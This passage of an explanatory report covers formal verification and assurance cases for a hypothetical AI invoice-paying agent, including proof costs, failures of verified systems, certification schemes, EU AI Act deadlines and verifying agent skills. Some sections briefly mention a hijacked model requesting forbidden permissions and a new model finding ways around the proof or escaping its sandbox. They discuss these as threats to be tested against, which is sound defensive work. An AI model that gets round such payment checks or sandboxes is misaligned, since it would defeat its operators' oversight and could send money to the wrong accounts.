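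A proof can close that gap for a small, important function. Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, began a Rocq proof about the rule meant to ensure that accounts can pay their transaction fees. This work started before anyone had begun the code, and within a few weeks it exposed a flaw in the design. The developers later proved that the production C++ function is equivalent to their model. An owner could do the same for the invoice agent's payment check and leave the rest of the runtime to bug-finding runs like Cherny's.

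### Estimating the cost of a proof

The headline figures measure different things, so a planner can't simply divide one by another.

| Project | What people proved | Lines of proof | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | A kernel of 8,700 lines of C follows its specification | 200,000 | 20 person-years |
| Anthropic and Theorem, 2026 | No crashes in 239 fuzz tests | 180 million | A few weeks |
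| AlphaProof Code, 2026 | Message security in one program | 6.5 million | Four weeks |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, 2026 | A theorem in pure mathematics | 13 million | 11 days |

A project that takes a few weeks can still involve a lot of labour. The Anthropic post has 15 authors and the AlphaProof Code report has nine. If all nine worked full-time for four weeks, they spent 36 person-weeks, although some may have done much less. Both groups also included experienced verification researchers, whom most companies would have to hire.

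The clearest figure for computing comes from the Fermat project. Anthropic reports that its agents used about six billion output tokens (the small pieces of text that a model generates), or about 460 per line of finished proof. At an assumed price of €20 per million output tokens, the proof would have cost about €120,000.

Applying the same rate to software gives these rough estimates:

| Proof | Output tokens | Cost at the assumed price |
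|---|---|---|
| One binary with 600,000 lines of proof | 280 million | €5,500 |
| AlphaProof Code | 3 billion | €60,000 |
| All 180 million lines for the fuzz tests | 83 billion | €1.7 million |

These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Machine-code proofs are repetitive, and tools may generate many of the lines without a language model, which would lower the cost. But the estimates leave out the input tokens agents use to read code and error messages. Failed attempts also use tokens. Failed early efforts contributed about 7% of the non-boilerplate lines in the finished Fermat proof, and agents may use many more tokens on a target they never prove.

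If the first estimate is roughly right, computing is a small part of the €400,000 initial cost in the earlier break-even calculation, and the specification, the environment model and the review would cost much more than the proof. For seL4, by contrast, Langley notes that engineers spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the kernel. AI seems to have reduced the largest cost of verification and left the others mostly unchanged.

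A small company can try AI-written proofs without a laboratory's budget. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise a well-known theorem about prime numbers in three days. The company could begin with one function, such as the payment check, and record the tokens used, the staff hours and how often someone had to correct the specification.

It could then repeat the same task with each new model to see how the cost changes. It should compare total cost, since a model that uses half as many tokens at three times the price per token costs 50% more. The total should include failed runs, because a model that fails less often may be cheaper overall even if each successful proof uses more tokens.

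### What this implies for a production agent runtime

None of these groups proved a whole production agent runtime correct, so what follows is inference. A complete proof would be much harder for such a runtime than for the programs in the two large campaigns.

An agent runtime is concurrent, since it may wait for a model, run several tools and receive a user's message at the same time. Two threads that each execute ten instructions can interleave them in 184,756 ways, and a proof has to cover them all. The no-crash proofs exclude threads, but the faults that Cherny's run found included race conditions. AWS had to use separate tools to reason about the locks in its Nitro engine, so proofs about concurrent code are possible, but 33 lines per instruction is probably too low an estimate for a runtime.

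A runtime also changes often. A proof about machine code applies to one binary, and a new compiler version can change the instructions even if the source code stays the same. If every release needed a new 600,000-line proof at the estimated €5,500, the proofs would cost €22,000 a year for a component that changes four times a year and about €1.4 million for a runtime released every working day. Agents can probably repair most proofs for less than new ones would cost, but someone also has to review the specification whenever the runtime gains a feature.

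The third difficulty is the number of libraries. A given runtime may include some of the 123 libraries, but their proofs don't transfer to an x86 server that links them dynamically. A runtime written in Python also depends on CPython, and nobody has formalised most of it. Even if no library ever crashed, the runtime could still call them in the wrong order or pass one the wrong amount.

It therefore makes sense to use AI to search the whole runtime for bugs after every major change, and to reserve proofs for the ledger, the payment check and the code that holds the bank credential. The search seems cheap, and developers can check each reported bug against the real program. The code to be proved should go in a separate process that handles one request at a time and uses very few libraries. That process would rarely need to change, and it is close to the kind of program that agents can already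 verify. A source-level proof is probably enough for one company, but a vendor that ships the same component to thousands of customers has more reason to verify the binary.

These limits may not last long. Leip's team has already proved a property of one x86 program that uses glibc, and supporting threads and dynamic linking would remove two more of the main exclusions.

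## Assembling the evidence for an assessor

Suppose the company has put the ledger, the payment check and the bank credential in a small verified process. An assessor, such as an internal auditor, a customer's security team or a licensed laboratory, must now decide whether the agent may pay real invoices. Accepted proofs alone are not enough to decide this, because each proof covers one component under its own assumptions.

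### Claims, argument and evidence

An assurance case gives an assessor a claim about the system, evidence such as proofs and test results, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. People usually divide a large claim into smaller ones until they can support each directly. The approach is well established in safety engineering. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil installations since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster.

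The claim has to be exact. "The agent never pays an unlisted account" might become "While the approved version runs in the approved configuration, no payment made with the agent's bank credential goes to an account that was missing from the supplier register when the runtime approved the payment." This claim doesn't cover payments by employees, and it allows a payment to a fraudster whom someone has registered as a supplier. An assessor who cares about either case needs another claim.

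The case should also state how strong each piece of evidence is. a16z crypto's *Trust boundary and review guide*, written for a system called Jolt, defines four terms. "Proven" means that a proof assistant derived the claim from the exact modelled instructions. "Checked" means that a tool compared files and would reject a mismatch. "Tested" means that a program tried selected examples, so even a million successful random tests count only as "tested". "Trusted" means that the claim assumes the component works.

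### The branch for unlisted accounts

The table sets out this branch of the company's case.

| Layer | Proof | Assumption | Test | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment check | Every bank instruction names a registered account | The formal register matches the real one | Remove the register lookup and confirm that the proof fails | Payments programmer |
| Compiled program | None | The compiler preserves the program's meaning | Compare program and model on random requests | Release engineer |
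| Code that contacts the bank | None | It sends the account number that the check approved | Simulate lost, repeated and partial replies | Payments programmer |
| Bank credential | None | Only the payment process can use it | Try to reach it from the agent's process and the PDF converter | Infrastructure engineer |
| Supplier register | No typed action changes it | Staff enter only genuine accounts, and nothing else can write to it | Telephone a sample of suppliers, and try to edit the register from the agent's process | Finance manager |
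| Bank | None | It pays the account named in the instruction | Compare bank statements with the ledger every day | Finance manager |

Suppose a payment is made using the agent's credential. Only the payment process can use that credential, so that process sent the instruction. The compiled program behaves like the verified one, so the payment check approved the account, which means the account was on the register. Neither the connecting code nor the bank changed the account number on the way, so the money went to a registered account.

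Only two of the six rows contain a proof, and the argument fails if any assumption it uses is false. The claim that the company pays only genuine suppliers depends on staff honesty, but the narrow claim doesn't. Each owner has to tell the assessor when an assumption stops being true. If an assumption has no named owner, an engineer could copy the bank credential to a second server without anyone revising the case.

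### Where verified systems have failed

An assessor with limited time should look first where earlier verified systems had faults. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months examining three systems that keep copies of data on several servers. They found 16 bugs:

- 11 in the interface code that connects the proved program to networks and disks;
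- 3 in the verification tools;
- 2 in the specifications.

Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for bugs in the proved protocols and found none. A year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. The researchers warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users.

The interface code usually had only a few hundred lines, but 9 of its 11 faults made servers crash or hang. One server deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Another bug let a client put a line break inside one command and have the server run it as two. Even code generated from a proved function ran out of stack space when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because the proof didn't cover memory use.

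Specifications account for a larger share of the bugs in later evidence. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in two partly verified cryptographic libraries. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum ratchet. The other four were in verified specifications and proofs, and one of these was a wrong constant. The lean-zip bugs described earlier were outside the proved code, like the first nine here.

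In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Cryspen, which makes the libcrux library, replies that not all of libcrux's code is verified yet and lists tools that users must trust. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) says that Cryspen closed the fixes Symbolic Software proposed and accused it of bad faith. Neither side's motives affect whether the constant was wrong, which anyone can check against the published standard.

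Neither study used a random sample, so the proportions don't predict where the invoice agent's faults will be. But both studies suggest that an assessor should spend more time on interfaces and specifications than on reading proof steps.

### Re-running the proofs

The assessor should run the proof checker on a separate machine, starting from source files. *Requirements on the Use of Coq in the Context of Common Criteria* (2021), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explains why. Coq (now Rocq) trusts the compiled library files it loads, so someone could tamper with a file after Coq has checked it. A plug-in can also make the kernel accept an invalid term.

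ANSSI therefore requires evaluators to use `coqchk`, a separate program that reloads and checks every compiled file without running plug-ins. They have to confirm from its output that it checked the main theorems. They also compare the Coq version with a list of known critical bugs. If `coqchk` finds an inconsistency, the affected part of the evaluation fails.

Dafny has no comparable small kernel, so an assessor of the payment check has to trust more software. Before the real run, the assessor should insert a plainly false statement and confirm that verification fails. Fonseca and colleagues found a build tool that would have failed this test. It stopped reading Dafny's output after the summary, which reported no errors, and missed the line saying that the prover had crashed. In one release the prover couldn't start because someone had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries. The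 build tool still reported success, even for programs that asserted "false".

### Assumptions that contradict each other

The assessor next uses the commands described earlier to list every axiom and assumption. ANSSI distinguishes axioms, which extend the logic, from hypotheses, which describe the product's surroundings. Developers may use only certain axioms from Coq's standard library, but they can write their own hypotheses.

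Suppose a programmer assumes that every supplier has exactly one account, and a colleague later assumes that the supplier Acme has two. Each assumption looks harmless, but they contradict each other, so anyone can prove anything from them, including that a payment to a stranger is safe. ANSSI requires developers to give an example, however trivial, that satisfies all their hypotheses at once.

Its illustration concerns permissions that a program can merge. A real implementation would be complicated, but whole numbers are enough to show that the hypotheses can't contradict each other. Permission n allows every action numbered n or lower, and merging two permissions gives the larger number. These numbers satisfy all the hypotheses. This doesn't show that the real product satisfies them, which needs separate evidence.

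ANSSI also warns about types with no members. Its example is a tree type in which every node must contain two smaller trees, with no smallest tree to start from. No such tree can exist, so any theorem about all such trees is vacuous. If a programmer defined payment requests this way by mistake, every safety theorem about those requests would be vacuous too.

### Completing the list of what the proofs trust

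A list of axioms covers only the assumptions the proof assistant tracks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification tools for zero-knowledge proofs, points out that two verified results can rest on very different assumptions, so an assessor can't tell from the word "verified" how much remains to be trusted. The survey counts the theorem statements as part of the trusted base.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) gives a useful inventory for security software that AI agents wrote in SPARK, a language designed for proof. It includes the match between each specification and the published standard, the source of random numbers, the network code, the unverified compiler and the build process. It also includes the tests, because an agent wrote both the tests and the code.

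Some gaps lie between two proofs. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) has one proof about a driver's source code and another about the compiler, but no single theorem connects them. The invoice agent could have a similar gap if the Dafny program identifies suppliers by number and the policy engine identifies them by name. Both proofs can then be valid even though two suppliers called Acme share one permission. The assessor should ask what each shared term means in each proof.

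AWS publishes a map of the assumptions behind s2n-bignum, its library of verified arithmetic routines. AWS explains that a proof connects a formal specification with a formal model, and that people have to assume each corresponds to something real. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in AWS's verified cryptography as in libcrux, but reports that the projects differed in how well they documented these failures, automated their proof runs and communicated their scope.

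### Matching the running program to the source

The company may have proved one version of the payment process and installed another. The assessor can check this if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same file. The assessor compiles the proved source and compares the cryptographic fingerprint of the result with that of the installed file. Making a build reproducible usually means using fixed versions of the compiler and libraries and removing anything that varies between builds, such as the date. If Dafny generates Python, the fingerprint has to cover the generated code, the Python interpreter and every library that the process loads.

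The assessor also needs remote attestation to check what the company's server is running, because the comparison shows only what the company built. When the server starts the program, trusted hardware records the fingerprint of the loaded code. The assessor sends a fresh random number, and the hardware signs a report containing that number and the fingerprint. The number prevents the company from replaying an old report. The assessor then checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the reproducible build.

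A matching fingerprint identifies the program but doesn't show that it is correct. It doesn't cover data that changes later, such as the supplier register, or rule out an attacker exploiting a bug after the program has started. The software that reads the report can also have faults. *TrustMee* (2026) isolates the component that interprets each platform's evidence, so a malicious component can't steal the key that signs results. But it can't detect an authorised component that interprets the evidence wrongly, or a false endorsement from a trusted party that an attacker has compromised.

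### Testing the interfaces and attacking the specification

The assessor should next inject faults into the outside systems the agent depends on. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that repeats and reorders network messages, interrupts disk writes and returns false errors from the operating system. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs they found. For the invoice agent, the equivalent is a simulated bank that times out after paying, sends the same confirmation twice or pays only part of an amount.

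*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) used a model checker on a payment workflow and found seven gaps. One appears when the payment processor approves only part of a charge, a feature that merchants can switch on. When run against an emulator of the processor, the unmodified code recorded charges of $16.80 against orders for $21.80 and marked the orders as paid, as the model checker had predicted.

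Two programs that read the same text need testing against each other because they may interpret it differently. An invoice agent might read "1.500" as one thousand five hundred, as a German would, while the bank reads it as one and a half. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), in which AI agents built verified checkers for other solvers, reports that independent reviewers found a spurious proof at a point where two programs read the same text, and that no human had read the trusted parsers.

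The reviewers also found defects in specifications that the agents' own tests had missed, and even in the published standards behind them, so the assessor should bring new examples. The earlier section on rules describes how to test them. Proofs can miss defects too. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of one system to disable the code that ignores repeated requests, and the proof still succeeded. The developers replied that their specification had never promised to execute each request only once. An assessor who finds that the invoice agent can pay an invoice twice may get the same answer, and should then ask for another claim that covers duplicate payments.

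### What certification schemes accept

Several certification schemes already give credit for proofs. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets stricter objectives for software whose failure would do more harm. Its supplement DO-333 lets developers meet some objectives with formal analysis instead of reviews or tests. They must show that the method is sound and justify each assumption. Airbus has replaced some unit tests with proofs in this way. Developers still test on the real computer, because a proof about source code doesn't cover the hardware.

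Common Criteria is used to certify security products. According to Secura's *Common Criteria for Software and Embedded Products*, a sponsor has an accredited laboratory evaluate a product against a chosen set of assurance requirements. The top two of the seven standard levels require a formal model of the security policy, and the highest also requires formal descriptions of the product's functions and high-level design. A level describes how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product's stated security claims, so a customer also has to read those claims to check that they cover what matters, such as payments.

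IEC 61508, a standard for industrial control and other safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. Its 2010 edition recommends formal proof at levels 2 and 3 and highly recommends it at level 4. It recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at levels 2 to 4.

Much of this suits an agent runtime, since the company can trace each rule to the code and the evidence, control versions, get an independent review and justify its tools. But the schemes mostly depend on developers specifying what the software will do. At the highest DO-178C level, for example, tests must show that each condition in a decision can affect the result by itself. That makes sense for the three conditions in the payment formula, but it has no useful equivalent for the billions of weights in a language model. Certificates also cover a fixed version, whereas a provider may replace its model at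 short notice.

The sensible approach is to certify the verified payment process and treat the model as an untrusted source of input. The certificate would then support the claim about unlisted accounts, but not a claim that the agent reads invoices correctly. Even for conventional software, how much a proof counts toward certification isn't settled everywhere. AWS (2024) told the US standards institute NIST that it was time to discuss how formal verification could influence the certification of cryptographic software.

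### What the law requires in late 2026

The EU's AI Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). A 2026 amendment moved the main deadline for most high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for another group to August 2028. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the duties themselves, which include risk management, data governance and human oversight, haven't changed. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI took effect on 2 August 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels has only gained time.

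Paying suppliers isn't one of the eight Annex III categories, so the invoice agent probably isn't high-risk. It would be high-risk if the company used it to rank job applicants. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that a business that repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use takes on a provider's duties. The assurance case should therefore state the approved use and require a new legal review if that use changes.

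In the United States, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework calls for verification and validation but doesn't require formal proof. NIST also began work on standards for AI agents in early 2026. Some sectors have their own rules. An EU bank using the agent would have to comply with the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers the testing of computer systems and the risks from technology suppliers. A US hospital has to protect patient data under HIPAA. A machine-checked proof doesn't replace the other duties under any of these laws, but it can support the technical part of the required documentation.

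### Assurance graded by risk

Liu proposed in July 2026 that regulators and buyers should demand more evidence for riskier agents. The risk factors include how independently the agent acts, how sensitive its data is, whether someone can reverse its actions, and which tools it can use. An internal agent that only reads documents would need much less evidence than one that sends messages or changes databases. The invoice agent would need a lot of evidence because a bank transfer is hard to reverse.

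Liu also wants separate approvals for the model, the agent runtime's configuration and the application. Existing rules usually treat these as one "AI system", so approving a model may implicitly approve any runtime around it. The runtime's documentation should list its tools, permissions, memory, sandbox and model providers. If the company omits a recommended safeguard, it should record that as a risk it has accepted.

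Liu's other main recommendation is to evaluate the model and runtime as a pair, since the same model can perform very differently in another runtime. This is the right way to measure how often the agent reads invoices correctly, but it isn't necessary for the claim about unlisted accounts because the proof covers every model. When the company changes models, it can keep the proof and repeat only the tests of the pair.

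Those tests need to cover whole tasks, because small errors accumulate. Liu calculates that if errors were independent, an agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. Liu adds that the success rate would fall faster if errors tended to cluster. I think the opposite is true if the average error rate is fixed, because the errors would then fall in fewer runs, leaving more runs without any.

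### Verifying add-on skills

A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The company might install one so that its invoice agent can handle credit notes. Liu recommends treating skills like any other third-party software, with version numbers, signatures and a record of their origin. A signature can show who published a skill, but not what its scripts do.

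Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, proposes to prove that a skill stays within the permissions it declares. Write D for the declared permissions and Π(τ) for the permissions that appear in a run τ. The goal, called capability containment, is

Π(τ) ⊆ D for every run τ.

Metere combines three methods. A static analyser reads the scripts and calculates every effect they might have. A typed interface rejects any request from the model for a permission outside D. A solver then searches for a sequence of requests, up to a fixed length, that changes something without a matching approved entry in the log. In Metere's example, the static analyser found that a skill for fetching and summarising web pages would also write to an undeclared cache folder, and it found this before the skill ran.

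The signed bundle contains the skill and the results of all three analyses. When the runtime loads the skill, it repeats the analyses and compares the results, so it doesn't have to trust whoever made the bundle. If someone has changed a script since signing, the check fails and the skill loses its "formal" status. This is a good model for other evidence, because most assurance documents can become outdated without anyone noticing.

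An assessor should be more cautious about the proof. Metere defines a run τ to include requests that the runtime refuses. A hijacked model can always generate a request for a forbidden permission, and that request appears in τ even though it is refused, so Π(τ) isn't contained in D. The main theorem is therefore false as stated, and the argument works only if Π counts only the effects that actually happen.

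Metere's released software is also weaker than the method in the paper. It searches scripts for text patterns instead of using a sound analyser, so it can miss a script that reaches a forbidden function indirectly. Its default search lists every possible sequence of requests. The paper's example has three permissions, one extra symbol for anything forbidden, and sequences of 100 requests, which gives 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, sequences. That is too many to list, and the paper uses the solver Z3 instead. Metere also assumes that the runtime is correct.

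Even a valid proof of containment might not protect the company's money. If the credit-note skill declares the permission to pay, every payment it causes is within D. Metere's runtime also stops asking a person to approve irreversible actions once a skill reaches the "formal" level. The invoice agent should keep its payment check for skills at every level and run their scripts where they can't reach the bank credential.

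### What to repeat after a change

The assurance case should list a fingerprint for every file, rule and tool that its evidence covers. Software can then mark a claim as unsupported when a file, rule or tool changes. The table shows what the company would have to repeat.

| Change | What still holds | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model or prompt | Proofs about payments | Tests of useful work, detector error rates and attempts to escape the sandbox |
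| New payment limit | Evidence about the bank credential | The finance manager's approval, the examples and the proof |
| New tool or skill | The payment proof, if its process hasn't changed | The list of outside effects and the tests of who can reach the credential and the register |
| New payment code | The approved rules | The proof, build comparison, attestation and interface tests |
| New compiler, library or operating system | The proof about the source code | Build comparison, attestation and interface tests |
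| New bank interface | The proof about the payment check | The simulated bank and the interface tests |

The first row includes sandbox tests because a new model may be better at finding a way around the proof. The last row is easy to overlook because nothing changes on the company's own machines, so its owner should arrange to get advance notice of the bank's updates.

Incidents show which assumptions were wrong. Suppose the daily comparison finds a payment to an account that isn't on the register. The company should suspend payments, preserve the logs and look for the instruction behind the payment. If the log contains an instruction for a registered account, either the connecting code or the bank changed it. If there is no instruction, something else probably used the credential. That would also invalidate the claim about the €20,000 daily limit, because that claim too assumes that nothing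 else uses the credential.

If the account was on the register at the time and someone removed it later, the narrow claim may have held even though the company paid a fraudster. The company should then change how staff approve new accounts, for example by requiring a second person to telephone the supplier, and add a claim about that procedure to the case. A new proof about the payment check wouldn't help. The company should also add each incident to the permanent tests. The assessor should decide whether payments may resume.
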